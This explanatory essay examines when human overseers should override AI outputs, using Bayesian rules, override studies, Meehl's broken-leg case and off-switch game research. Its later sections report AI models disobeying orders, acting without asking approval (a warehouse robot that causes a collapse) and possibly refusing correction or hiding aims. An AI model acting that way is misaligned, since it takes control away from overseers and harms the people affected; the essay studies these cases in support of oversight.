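# When human overseers should override an AI system using their own world model

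## What it means to override an AI system

Human oversight of an AI system means that a person monitors the system's outputs and can stop or change them. Hospitals, courts, universities and software companies all use it. The overseer can rarely test every output. Often they just notice that one does not fit what they know of the world, and they have to decide whether to override it. Overriding sometimes improves the result and sometimes introduces an error.

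In a hypothetical case, a hospital's software recommends discharging an 82-year-old man who is recovering from pneumonia. His temperature is normal, his blood results are good, and his record lists a wife at home who looks after him. The nurse on the ward knows that his wife, his only carer, died two days ago, so the nurse holds the discharge. The software is realistic, as National Nurses United (2026), a US nurses' union, lists discharge plans among the outputs hospital AI tools can generate.

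The nurse is the overseer, a person with the authority to review an AI system's output or action and to stop or change it. Holding the discharge is an override, which means the overseer replaces, reverses or blocks an output because they judge it wrong.

The wife's death becomes an objection only because of the nurse's world model. A world model is what a person knows about how things work and what normally happens, which they use to form expectations. The nurse knows that a weak old man who cannot shop or cook for himself tends to end up back in hospital. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) builds a similar idea into its definitions by assuming that the human has an inner model of how the data arise, and so can make their own prediction about each case. Without that prediction, the person would have nothing to compare with the system's.

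When the nurse compares the recommendation with that expectation and finds that they clash, the nurse is making a plausibility check, which means judging an output by whether it fits one's world model, without testing it directly. Stanislav Petrov made a famous check of this kind on 26 September 1983. As Hallsworth recounts in *Who wants to be the human in the loop?*, Petrov was on duty in a Soviet early-warning centre when he saw alarms reporting an American nuclear attack, and he correctly judged that they were false.

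Overseers rely on plausibility because full checking is slow. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to review an AI system's marks on 82 student answers. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating.

### The four outcomes of a review

An output is right or wrong, and the overseer accepts or overrides it, so a review can end in four ways. Accepting a right output and overriding a wrong one are successes. The two failures are a harmful override, which replaces a right output with a worse one, and a missed error, which is a wrong output that the overseer accepts. Much of the literature calls these failures under-reliance and over-reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a literature review of how researchers measure reliance, defines under-reliance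 as rejecting correct advice and over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice.

Overseers should be judged by the correct outputs they override as well as the errors they catch. Harmful overrides often go unnoticed because the correct output never took effect. If a system gives the right yes-or-no answer 950 times in 1,000, an overseer who overrides every answer catches all 50 errors but spoils 950 correct answers. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, describe monitoring as a signal detection task, in which the overseer gathers cues until the evidence warrants stepping in. In any task of this kind, a person can catch more errors by acting on weaker evidence, but will also raise more false alarms.

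Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, counted all four outcomes. They asked 240 people in Germany and Austria, none of them professional car dealers or appraisers, whether the asking prices in used-car listings were reasonable or too high. Each person judged 16 listings with advice from the model GPT-5.1 on the screen. Three independent car experts supplied the right answers, and the researchers chose the listings so that the advice was right exactly 75% of the time. The 3,840 decisions came out like this:

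| | Person accepts the advice | Person overrides the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is right (75%) | Right output accepted: 54.2% | Harmful override: 20.8% |
| Advice is wrong (25%) | Missed error: 15.3% | Wrong output overridden: 9.7% |

These people corrected about 370 of the system's wrong answers, nearly four in ten, but they also changed about 800 right answers to wrong ones. Their final accuracy was 63.9%, when accepting all the advice unread would have given them 75%. In a two-way choice like this, final accuracy is the system's accuracy, plus the share of cases in which the person corrects an error, minus the share in which the person introduces one: 75 + 9.7 − 20.8 = 63.9%.

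Some participants saw only the system's verdict. Others also saw its verdicts based on the photographs alone and on the specifications alone, with a written explanation for each verdict. This second group was more accurate (66.9% against 61.8%) but caught fewer errors (8.9% of all decisions, against 10.9%). The main difference was that they agreed with the system more often, whether it was right or wrong. Ranking the groups by errors caught would therefore have put the less accurate group first.

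These were lay people judging car prices with little information beyond the listing, so there is no reason to expect the same two-to-one ratio of harmful to helpful overrides from an experienced nurse. The calculation also treats all mistakes as equally serious, which they seldom are. If each error caught had mattered more than about 2.1 answers spoiled, the same overrides would have done more good than harm. That is quite possible on a hospital ward, where keeping a patient for an unnecessary extra night does much less harm than sending home a frail man who then collapses alone.

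Knowing how often a person overrides an AI system tells us very little about the accuracy of the final decisions, which also depends on which outputs the person overrides. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of a system that is right two times in three and a person who overrides one output in three. Final accuracy is 100% if the person overrides only wrong outputs and 33.3% if they override only right ones.

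An overseer can be right to reject an AI system's treatment plan or computer program and still replace it with another bad one, because a plan or program can be wrong in many ways. This can't happen when only two verdicts are possible, as when a price is either reasonable or too high, because overriding the wrong verdict automatically gives the right one.

### Three grounds for an override

The nurse overrides because of a fact that the software lacks. Private information is the set of facts relevant to a case that the overseer has and the system does not. The classic example is the psychologist Paul Meehl's broken-leg case, in which a rare and decisive fact of this kind makes a prediction wrong. There is some evidence that good overseers use private information. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, describes a group of judges who did better than the algorithm advising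 them. Researchers trained a model on further details from the case reports, including race, homelessness, aggravating circumstances and the recommendation of a pretrial officer. The added details made the model better at predicting the decisions of the judges who beat the algorithm, and worse at predicting those of the other judges. This suggests that the better judges were using facts about the case that the algorithm never had, though it is unclear which facts helped them.

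An overseer can also have the same facts as the AI system but interpret them differently. Suppose the wife is alive and the record contains everything the nurse knows, including the result of a walking test. The software's score treats the result as a pass, but the nurse, who has seen many such results, takes it as a warning. The same is true of a radiologist who disagrees with an AI tool about whether a scan shows bleeding in the brain, and it was true of the people judging used cars.

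In another version, the wife has died, the hospital has updated the record, and the nurse accepts the software's estimate that the man will probably not need readmission. The nurse still refuses to discharge him, because a man should not spend the week of his wife's funeral alone. The software's makers built it to free beds safely, and the nurse rejects that goal, or at least rejects it as the only one. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) makes a related distinction between inaccurate and unfair outputs. Goals can also differ without any ethical disagreement. *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences* (2025) points out that when one recommender serves two people who want different things, it must be misaligned with at least one of them.

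Comparing accuracy can settle a dispute about missing facts or about how to interpret the facts. Both sides want the same outcome, such as the patient staying well for a month, so over enough cases one can count who was right more often. This count is the right kind of evidence, though it is hard to get in practice because if the nurse keeps the man in, nobody finds out how he would have fared at home.

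A count of that sort cannot settle a dispute over the goal, because the two sides disagree about what to count. This problem arises in selective college admissions, where officers weigh criteria that have no common scale and no single answer is objectively correct. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), a field experiment in that setting, therefore tested only whether a different score would have led to a different decision about the same applicant, not whether the officers or the algorithm were right.

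It can be hard for an observer to tell whether an override reflects a disagreement about facts or about values. *Man and machine* cites research on sentencing in which a defendant's age, marital status, employment and race all predicted when judges departed from algorithmic advice. A judge who is more lenient with young defendants may be misjudging their risk, or may think young people deserve mercy whatever their risk. Where departures correlate with race, the judge may also simply be biased. Overseers who are often wrong about the facts can defend their overrides by appealing to values, and a system's designers can dismiss a moral objection as a mistake. It helps to ask whether a good forecast would change the overseer's mind, because if it would, the dispute was about facts.

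When an overseer objects to the system's goal, overriding one case at a time is a clumsy remedy, because the same objection will come up in the next case. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, in which a person corrects single outputs, from systemic oversight, in which people redesign or retrain the system. An objection to the goal is mostly a matter for systemic oversight.

### Authority and good reason

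An overseer has authority to override when they have permission and a working means of doing it. They have good reason to override when, given what they know and what is at stake, doing so is more likely to help than to harm. People can have either without the other. *AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026) describes Susan, a fictional nurse based on the experiences of real ones. Susan has asked not to work a certain shift, but in a week of trying she cannot find anyone on the staff who is able to override the AI scheduling system, so even an excellent reason would make no difference.

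*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) draws the same distinction in philosophical terms, between causal power and epistemic access. Causal power is the ability to make a real change to the system or its effects, which an overseer with a broken stop button lacks. Epistemic access is knowing enough about the situation to see what to do and when. The paper adds self-control, which a bored or exhausted person may lose, and fitting intentions. It argues that oversight is effective only when the overseer has all four.

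Law deals mainly with the authority to override. The European Union's AI Act requires that the people who oversee high-risk systems be able to disregard, override or reverse an output and to halt the system, according to the European Commission's *Article 14* page. Article 14 also requires that they be able to understand the system's limits and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept what an automated system says. It contains no test for when an override would be right and no similar warning about harmful overrides. The high-risk rules will apply from 2 December 2027, and from 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline.

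In the United States, the argument has been about protecting clinicians who use their authority to override AI. National Nurses United backed a California bill, AB 2575, that would have let clinicians override AI-driven decisions without retaliation. Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 30 September 2026 but signed another bill that leaves professional judgment with the clinician. A federal bill to protect health professionals who override AI outputs had a reading in the Senate in October 2025, according to LegiScan's *Right to Override Act* (2025) page.

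Overseers need protection because those with formal authority to override a system may not feel able to use it. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes operators who do not override because they fear the consequences if the system later proves right, or because they feel unqualified to challenge it. Sometimes reviewers lack even the formal authority. When the British exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades in 2020, about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted, and Ofqual's own external advisory group could not change how the regulator applied the algorithm.

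Yet more authority does not by itself produce better overrides. The people judging used cars had complete freedom to reject the advice, and using that freedom lowered their scores. An overseer can also have good reason to override and still turn out to be wrong. The nurse in the invented case would have good reason to hold the discharge even if a neighbour had already arranged to move in without the ward's knowledge.

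### Two research traditions

Much of what researchers know about when to trust such judgments comes from two traditions that have often been at odds. In one, naturalistic decision-making, researchers study how experienced people make decisions on the job, under time pressure and uncertainty. The psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues helped to found it in the 1980s with field studies of experts such as fire commanders. Researchers in this tradition visit workplaces, ask people what they noticed, and reconstruct how a cue led to a decision. They tend to come away impressed by experience, and Petrov's night at the early-warning centre is the kind of episode they study. Their method is good for showing how a successful hunch worked, but it seldom produces a count of the hunches that failed.

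Studies comparing human with statistical prediction supply that tally. In 1954 Meehl reviewed studies that compared clinicians' predictions with those of simple statistical formulas, and the formulas did as well or better in nearly all of them. Researchers have continued to make such comparisons for seventy years, and in newer ones the person often sees the algorithm's answer before deciding. *Man and machine* cites a 2019 experiment by Green and Chen, in which people who received algorithmic recommendations predicted more accurately than people who did not, but still did significantly worse than the algorithm alone. These comparisons have a limitation too. When a study gives both sides the same file, it excludes anything the person would have learned elsewhere, such as a nurse hearing that the patient's wife was dead.

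## Who is probably right when the overseer and the system disagree

Suppose a radiologist and an AI tool disagree about whether a scan shows bleeding in the brain. The radiologist can make a first estimate of who is right just from knowing how often each of them is usually right. Suppose the tool is right on 90% of scans and the radiologist on 75% (invented figures), and that their errors are independent, so the radiologist does no better or worse than usual on the scans the tool gets wrong.

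On a yes-or-no question, two parties disagree exactly when one is right and the other is wrong. The tool alone is right on 0.90 × 0.25 = 22.5% of scans, and the radiologist alone is right on 0.10 × 0.75 = 7.5%. They therefore disagree on 30% of scans, and the tool is right in 22.5 ÷ 30 = 75% of those disagreements. If the tool were right on 99% of scans, it alone would be right on 24.75% and the radiologist alone on 0.75%, so the tool would be right in about 97% of disagreements.

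The radiologist is as accurate as before, but the better tool makes so few errors that almost every disagreement now comes from a mistake by the radiologist. A faster way to get the same result is to divide the tool's odds of being right by the radiologist's. Dividing 9 to 1 by 3 to 1 gives odds of 3 to 1 that the tool is right when they disagree, and dividing 99 to 1 by 3 to 1 gives 33 to 1. People who know nothing else about a case should trust their own judgment over the tool's only if they are more accurate than it is.

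Who is probably right also depends on how common each answer is. Suppose the tool is right on 80% of scans and the radiologist on 75%, whether or not there is bleeding, and 60% of scans are clear. Out of 1,000 scans, the tool wrongly reports bleeding and the radiologist correctly sees none on 600 × 0.75 × 0.20 = 90. The tool correctly reports bleeding and the radiologist misses it on 400 × 0.80 × 0.25 = 80. So when only the tool reports bleeding, the radiologist is right 90 times in 170, or 53%, despite being less accurate overall. When only the radiologist sees bleeding, the tool is right two times in three.

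Lagziel and Tsodikovich (2024), in *Working with AI*, built an economic model of a person who decides after seeing an AI's answer. In their "guided strategy", the person settles every disagreement by choosing the answer that is true in more cases overall. They find that this works best when the person and the AI are about equally accurate. In the example, it gives 81% accuracy, against 80% for the tool alone. If the tool were 90% accurate and the radiologist 75%, the strategy would beat the tool alone only if one answer were true in more than 75% of cases, and always giving that answer would then be more accurate than the radiologist.

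### When an alarm justifies an override

These calculations treat all disagreements alike, but overseers usually doubt the system because a particular output looks wrong to them. We can call that judgment an alarm. Its hit rate is the share of wrong outputs that set it off, and its false-alarm rate is the share of right outputs that do. The hit rate divided by the false-alarm rate is the alarm's likelihood ratio, which is how many times as likely an alarm is when the system is wrong as when it is right. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the system is wrong after an alarm are the odds beforehand multiplied by this ratio.

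Whether to act on the alarm also depends on costs. An override has the lower expected cost when the chance that the system is wrong, times the cost of a missed error, exceeds the chance that it is right, times the cost of a harmful override. Rearranging gives the rule:

odds that the system is wrong × likelihood ratio of the alarm > cost of a harmful override ÷ cost of a missed error

Economists use the same rule for other yes-or-no choices. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024) applies it to hiring. A manager should hire an applicant if the probability that the applicant is good exceeds a threshold. That threshold is the loss from a bad hire divided by the sum of that loss and the loss from rejecting a good applicant.

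If a system is wrong 1% of the time, and its overseer flags 60% of wrong outputs and 5% of right ones, then in 10,000 outputs the overseer flags 60 of the 100 wrong ones and 495 of the 9,900 right ones. The chance that a flagged output is wrong is therefore 60 in 555, or about 11%. The rule gives the same result, since prior odds of 1 to 99 times a likelihood ratio of 12 (60% divided by 5%) give odds of about 0.12.

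If a missed error and a harmful override do equal damage, the odds of an error have to exceed 1 to justify an override. The overseer should therefore accept the output despite the alarm, since overriding every flagged output would fix 60 and spoil 495. If a missed error does ten times as much damage as a harmful override, the odds have to exceed only 0.1, and the overseer should override. The margin is narrow, because overriding every flagged output would avoid 600 units of damage and cause 495.

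If the system's error rate is 0.1%, the same overseer flags 6 wrong outputs and about 500 right ones. The chance that a flagged output is wrong falls to 1.2%, so overriding is no longer justified even if accepting a wrong output is ten times as bad as overriding a right one. The table also includes a less reliable system for comparison.

| System's error rate | Wrong outputs flagged, per 10,000 | Right outputs flagged, per 10,000 | Chance that a flagged output is wrong | An override pays if a missed error costs more than |
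|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 600 | 450 | 57% | 0.75 times a harmful override |
| 1% | 60 | 495 | 11% | 8.25 times |
| 0.1% | 6 | 500 | 1.2% | 83 times |

The overseer's skill is the same in every row. A habit of overriding that worked well with last year's system can therefore do harm with this year's, even if the overseer's judgment has not become worse.

Alarms also vary in strength, and a strong one can justify an override when vague unease does not. Suppose the overseer acts only when something looks badly wrong, and this happens with 30% of wrong outputs and 0.2% of right ones. The likelihood ratio is then 150. If the system's error rate is 1%, the chance that it is wrong after such an alarm is 60%, so overriding is the better choice even if a mistaken override does as much harm as a missed error. However, an overseer who waits for strong alarms misses more of the system's errors than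 one who also acts on weaker ones.

The rule assumes that the overseer replaces a wrong output with a right one, which is optimistic for a treatment plan or a computer program. If the replacement works only half the time, an override prevents only half the harm of a missed error on average, so the alarm must be twice as strong to justify it. In the example with a 1% error rate and a tenfold difference in harm, this makes accepting the output the better choice again.

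The rule should also weigh errors by their outcomes, but overseers may weigh them differently. In Lagziel and Tsodikovich's model, people can find it worse to be wrong alone than to be wrong along with the AI. Suppose a right decision is worth +1 to the person, a shared error −1 and a lone error −3. Suppose also that the person is right 80% of the time and that one of the two possible answers is true in 60% of cases. The model then implies that the person serves their own interests best by always following the AI once its accuracy passes 75%. A slight improvement that takes the AI past that point therefore lowers the accuracy of the final decisions from 81% to 75%, because the person now defers in a class of disagreements where they would have been right two times in three.

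Doctors' gut feelings about sick children illustrate the trade-off, though without any AI. Pulse, a magazine for British GPs, reported a study of children whom doctors had examined and judged not to be severely ill. About 0.2% of them later went into hospital with a serious infection. Doctors were more than 25 times as likely to have noted a feeling that something was wrong in those children as in the others. Acting on that feeling would have caught two of the six missed cases but also caused 44 false alarms.

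Even with a likelihood ratio of about 25, the feeling was right only 2 times in 46. By the rule, acting on it makes sense if missing a case of sepsis or meningitis is more than 22 times as bad as a needless second look, and most parents would surely say it is. Six cases are very little evidence, however, and a larger study was less encouraging. *What gives rise to clinician gut feeling, its influence on management decisions* (Turnbull, Lucas and colleagues, 2018) reports on 8,377 children with coughs and respiratory infections. Clinicians had a gut feeling that something was wrong in 20% of them. Once the researchers adjusted for other factors, the feeling no longer predicted who would go into hospital.

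Turnbull and colleagues could predict the gut feeling fairly well from signs the clinicians had already written down, such as pallor or crackling in the chest, so the feeling may have largely repeated those signs. The rule's likelihood ratio has to measure what the alarm adds to the information the system has already used, so an alarm that only repeats that information adds nothing, even if it predicts trouble well on its own.

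### When both make the same mistakes

Overseers and systems also tend to fail on the same cases, since some cases, such as a blurred scan, are hard for both. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) measured this overlap on 3,957 questions that bear on AI safety, such as whether an agent's plan is dangerous or whether a model is being deceptive. Three people recruited online answered each question, and the researchers took the most common answer as the group's. The groups were right 62.5% of the time and the AI model Sonnet 65.3%, but the groups were right on only 36.7% of the questions that Sonnet got wrong.

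The size of the overlap has a simple measure, the covariance of the errors. It is the share of cases on which both are wrong, minus the share that independence would produce. Here both were wrong on 22% of questions, when independence would give 13%, so the covariance is 9 percentage points. Shi and colleagues show how it enters the arithmetic:

share where only the overseer is right = (overseer's accuracy × system's error rate) − covariance

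share where only the system is right = (system's accuracy × overseer's error rate) − covariance

With independent errors, people could have corrected Sonnet on 21.7% of the questions. They could in fact correct it on 12.7%.

Overlapping errors reduce both shares by the same amount, so the less accurate party loses a larger fraction of its share. If the errors of the radiologist and the 90% tool have a covariance of 5 points, the radiologist's share falls from 7.5% to 2.5% and the tool's from 22.5% to 17.5%. The tool is then right in 87.5% of disagreements, up from 75%.

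Even if their errors overlap less than chance would predict, the radiologist is wrong in most disagreements. In the best case, the errors don't overlap at all. Out of every 100 scans, the radiologist then correctly reads the 10 that the tool gets wrong but misreads 25 that the tool gets right, and so is right in 10 of 35 disagreements. On yes-or-no questions, the difference between these two counts always equals the gap in accuracy, here 15 scans in every 100, so the less accurate party is wrong in most disagreements however much the errors overlap.

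Overlap lowers the hit rate in the rule for a single override. An overseer might catch 60% of errors in general but only 20% of the errors this system makes. With the same 5% false-alarm rate, the likelihood ratio drops from 12 to 4. If the system errs 1% of the time, there is then a 4% chance that it is wrong when the overseer raises an alarm, and an override is worthwhile only if a missed error does about 25 times as much harm as a needless override. A hit rate measured on planted mistakes, or on an older system's mistakes, can therefore be badly misleading.

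Shi and colleagues chose sets of questions on which a test model scored below 70%, which left people plenty to correct. People had less to correct in an earlier study with a wider gap in ability. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared groups of lay people, who were right 49.9% of the time, with GPT-5-mini, which was right 68.9% of the time. The people alone were right on 8.9% of items, which implies that the model alone was right on about 28%. Going with the people whenever exactly one side was right would have introduced roughly three errors for each one it removed.

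Overseers could still improve accuracy if they could tell which disagreements to act on. With a perfect way of choosing between the groups and Sonnet, Shi and colleagues would have reached 78.0% accuracy. They tried 260 combinations of tasks, confidence measures and pairings, but even the best method for each averaged 0.3 points below the better of the two sources alone. One difficulty is that neither the model's stated confidence nor the agreement among people predicted very reliably who was right.

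Despite the overlap, a second AI would not necessarily make a better overseer. Errors had a correlation of about 0.41 between people and models, and 0.60 between Sonnet and another model, Gemini. People were similarly accurate and their mistakes differed more from the model's, so they had more corrections to offer. They lose some of this independence when they see the model's suggestions first. Raters who did were right in 20.6% of the cases Sonnet got wrong.

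### What the right to override is worth

Before any single override, someone has to decide whether the overseer should have the power to override at all. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016), the best-known analysis of this question, uses a simple game in which a robot is considering an action. The robot can act at once, bypassing the human; switch itself off, which is worth zero; or propose the action and wait while the human allows it or switches the robot off. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the human. The human knows how good or bad the action would be for them, but the robot is unsure.

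Suppose the human is rational, meaning they allow the action exactly when it would do them good. Then waiting for the human's decision is never worse for the robot than acting or switching off. If the human allows the action, the robot does what it would have done anyway, and if the human stops it, the robot avoids doing harm. Waiting is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could either help or harm the human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to a standard result in decision theory, that free information never lowers the expected value of a decision.

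Humans make mistakes, of course. Take an action worth +10 with probability 0.9 and −50 with probability 0.1. With no oversight it is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 on average. A perfect overseer would block only the bad cases and raise this to 9. Now suppose the overseer errs at rate e, blocking a good action with probability e and allowing a bad one with the same probability. The average value is

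0.9 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.1 × e × 50 = 9 − 14e

This exceeds 4 only if e is below 5/14, or about 0.36. Even a fairly poor overseer is better than none, because the harm, though rare, is large.

If the chance of harm is only 1%, the action is worth 9.4 without oversight and 9.9 − 10.4e with it. The overseer now helps only if e is below 0.5/10.4, or about 0.05. An overseer who is right 90% of the time would raise the value of the first action from 4 to 7.6, but would lower the value of the second from 9.4 to about 8.9, mostly by blocking harmless actions.

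Real overseers seldom make both kinds of mistake equally often. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) includes a version in which the human can err at different rates on good and bad actions. In that version, with the overseer who has a 60% hit rate and a 5% false-alarm rate, the value of the first action rises from 4 to 6.55, while the value of the second falls from 9.4 to 9.2.

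The rule for a single override leads to the same conclusions. Blocking a good action means a loss of 10, and allowing a bad one means a loss of 50. With a 10% chance of harm, an alarm's likelihood ratio must therefore exceed 9 × 10/50 = 1.8 to justify an override. With a 1% chance, it must exceed 99 × 10/50 = 19.8. This overseer's ratio is 12, which justifies an override at the 10% chance of harm but not at 1%.

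These limits apply to overseers who act on every doubt. An overseer who knew the odds would see that the alarm in the second case was too weak and let the action through, so having the power to stop it would make no difference. The right to override does harm only when people use it badly, which suggests teaching overseers when an alarm is strong enough to act on before taking that right away from them.

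Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also consider human error, but in a gentler form, in which people mostly go wrong when little is at stake. If the robot's belief about the action's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting over the robot's next best option is

σ² × (how steeply the human's chance of allowing the action rises with its value, on average) − |μ| × (chance that the human overrules the robot's best guess)

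The first term is what the human's judgment contributes, and it grows with the robot's uncertainty. The second is what the robot would lose if the human intervened at random. When the robot is nearly certain and the human is unreliable, the second term outweighs the first. The paper gives the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to show the toddler an off switch.

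A companion paper, *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017), looks at orders instead of a switch. In its model, a human who knows what they want but sometimes orders the wrong thing supervises a robot that tries to work out their preferences from the orders. The paper proves that the best possible robot obeys every order if and only if the human is perfectly rational. Otherwise, a robot that sometimes disobeys can serve the human better, and the more mistakes the human makes, the more such a robot can eventually improve on full obedience.

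That proof assumes the robot has the right model of what people might care about. In simulations, Milli and colleagues removed some of the features that mattered to the human from the robot's model. The robot then obeyed less than it should have, and could do worse than if it had simply followed orders. Adding irrelevant features was much less harmful, since it made the robot more obedient and the robot still performed better than a blindly obedient one.

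The paper also proposes a test in which the robot obeys the first ten orders regardless and checks how often it can make sense of a first order under its own model. If it often cannot, the model is probably missing something and the robot should keep obeying. The paper advises that systems err on the side of obedience for now. A system should therefore follow an overseer's well-founded override even when its own calculation favors a different action, because a system that is missing something important may be just as confident as one that isn't.

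### When the system knows more than the overseer

In the original game the human knows the value of the action, which is a generous assumption about someone supervising a capable system. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop it. In their example an assistant has code for deleting files. The user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and the assistant knows which version the code suits. All four combinations are equally likely:

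| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user's best policy is to allow the code on version 2.0 and refuse it on version 1.0, for an average payoff of 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs the older code without asking and asks only about the newer code, which can crash the computer. So even a perfectly rational user whose assistant has the same goals can be better off without a veto over everything. Garber and colleagues also prove that if one party knows everything relevant that the other knows, that party can safely decide alone. The decision is harder when each knows something the other doesn't. Giving the human more information can then sometimes make it optimal for the AI to defer less.

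A veto is also of little use to an overseer who doesn't know when to use it. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) describes a warehouse robot about to grab an item from a high shelf. The move is worth +430 if the shelf is sound and −840 if a bracket is broken. The operator puts the chance of a broken bracket at 30%, which gives the move an expected value of 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = +49, so the operator would approve it. The robot's sensors show that the bracket is broken. But asking would reduce the payoff by 100, and the robot expects the operator to approve anyway, so it grabs the item without asking and the stack falls.

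If the operator and the system both understood a request for approval to mean "I have found a hazard", the operator would stop the move. A reliable warning helps an overseer in this position more than greater authority or closer observation, because nothing visible from the warehouse floor would have revealed the bracket.

### If the aims or the error rate are unknown

The calculations assume that oversight takes no time or effort. Garber and colleagues cite work by Freedman and Gleave showing that the main results of the off-switch game fail without this assumption. The calculations also assume that there is only one decision and that stopping is harmless, which is untrue of a surgical robot halfway through an operation. *The Oversight Game* (2025) relaxes the single-decision assumption by modelling an AI that learns over many steps when to ask and when to act alone. Two other assumptions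 matter more to someone deciding whether to override, namely that the system's error rate and its aims are both known.

An error rate of 0.1% is hard to establish. To be 95% confident that the rate is no higher, testers would have to check about 3,000 outputs and find no errors, and the result would hold only for similar cases. Suppose tests do put the rate at 0.1%, but there is a 20% chance that the overseer's cases are unlike the test cases and that the system gets 5% of them wrong. The average error rate is then 0.8 × 0.1% + 0.2 × 5% = 1.08%. When the overseer with the 60% hit rate raises an alarm, the chance that the system is wrong is now 12%, compared with 1.2% at the tested error rate. If a missed error is ten times as bad as a harmful override, this doubt alone changes the better choice from accepting the output to overriding it.

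Doubt about the system's aims has a similar effect because it increases the possible harm. Suppose the action with a 1% chance of causing a harm of 50 also carries a 0.5% chance that the agent is pursuing some other goal and will cause its overseers a harm of 1,000. The highest error rate at which an overseer still helps then goes back up from about 0.05 to about 0.36. This assumes the overseer is as good at spotting such actions as any others, which is doubtful, since an agent with something to hide would favour actions that look normal.

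Such an agent would also have no reason to leave its off switch alone. The robot in the game accepts correction because it shares the human's goal and treats the human's choice as evidence about how to achieve it. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), Carey found that even a robot designed to accept correction this way may refuse it if it has mistaken beliefs about people's rationality or values. Overseers who are unsure of a system's aims therefore need a way to stop it that works without its cooperation.

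## Facts the overseer has and the system lacks

An overseer's objection carries most weight when it rests on a fact the system never had, because the system can't already have taken that fact into account. Paul Meehl considered how decisive such a fact needs to be. In his 1954 book, *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, he compared clinicians with formulas. In a short 1957 paper, *When Shall We Use Our Heads Instead of the Formula?*, he asked what clinicians should do when a formula's prediction about a particular person differs from their own.

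### The professor with the broken leg

In Meehl's example, a sociologist uses an equation based on a professor's age, academic subject and introversion score to estimate a 90% chance that he will go to the cinema tonight. Then the family doctor reports that the professor has just broken his leg. No sensible sociologist would keep the 90% estimate. The equation leaves out broken legs only because they are so rare that there were none in the sociologist's sample of several hundred people.

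Meehl picked out four features that make this case clear. A broken leg is an objective fact that anyone can confirm with some effort. Its effect on mobility is nearly certain, as an enormous number of cases have shown. The effect doesn't depend on other things about the person, such as their religion or intelligence. Predicting the missed film from the broken leg also requires no doubtful theory.

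The equation's 90% chance that the professor will go out means odds of 9 to 1. To lower that chance to 1%, a fact has to be about 890 times as common among professors who stay at home as among those who go out. A freshly broken leg may well be that strong. A hunch about the professor's mood might have a likelihood ratio of 3, which would lower the chance only to 75%, so the equation's prediction would still be more likely right than wrong.

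In the discharge example, the death of the old man's wife nearly meets all four conditions. The ward can confirm it with a phone call, and it takes no theory to see that she can no longer look after him. But other facts could cancel its effect, since a daughter or a neighbour might have moved in. A nurse who asks about this before holding the discharge has a much stronger case.

### The patient Jones and the actuary's reply

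Meehl contrasted the professor with a patient called Jones. A formula makes one prediction about Jones, but a clinician who has studied him expects something else, based on an interpretation of his psychology. Another clinician might not see the same pattern in Jones. The pattern is loosely linked to the outcome and may affect different patients differently, and the clinician's reasoning relies on a theory that other psychologists dispute.

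The clinician can still reasonably argue that the formula's success rate is an average over many people, and that Jones may belong to an untabulated subclass for which the formula does much worse. Meehl accepted that clinicians might notice such exceptions. But he imagined an actuary replying that the claim can be checked by counting how often the formula was wrong in the cases this clinician has declared exceptional.

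Suppose the formula is right 75% of the time on a yes-or-no question, and the clinician has overridden it 40 times. Without special insight, the clinician will have corrected about 10 errors and spoiled 30 right answers. Now suppose the clinician has correctly identified a group of cases in which the formula is right only 60% of the time. Overriding it in 40 of those cases would still spoil 24 right answers and correct only 16.

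Some psychologists rejected this kind of counting altogether. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, recounts that Meehl's book quotes Gordon Allport arguing that a delinquent from a broken home does not have an 80% chance of reoffending just because 80% of such delinquents do. Allport thought the causes lie in the pattern of the individual's life. Recht sets this beside a reply by the epidemiologist Austin Bradford Hill, who argued that if every patient were unique, clinicians could not learn from their earlier patients either. The same reply applies to an overseer's world model, because the nurse's expectation that a frail man living alone will return to hospital comes largely from what happened to others like him.

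By 1957 Meehl had found 27 studies that compared clinicians with statistical methods. The statistical method was clearly better in 17, and the two were about equal in the other 10. He thought some of the studies did not show clinicians at their best, but he wanted those who said so to run better ones. He thought clinicians would mostly have to rely on their own judgment, because most questions had no formula. When a formula did exist and disagreed with them, he said they should override it if the situation was as clear as a broken leg, and otherwise "very, very seldom".

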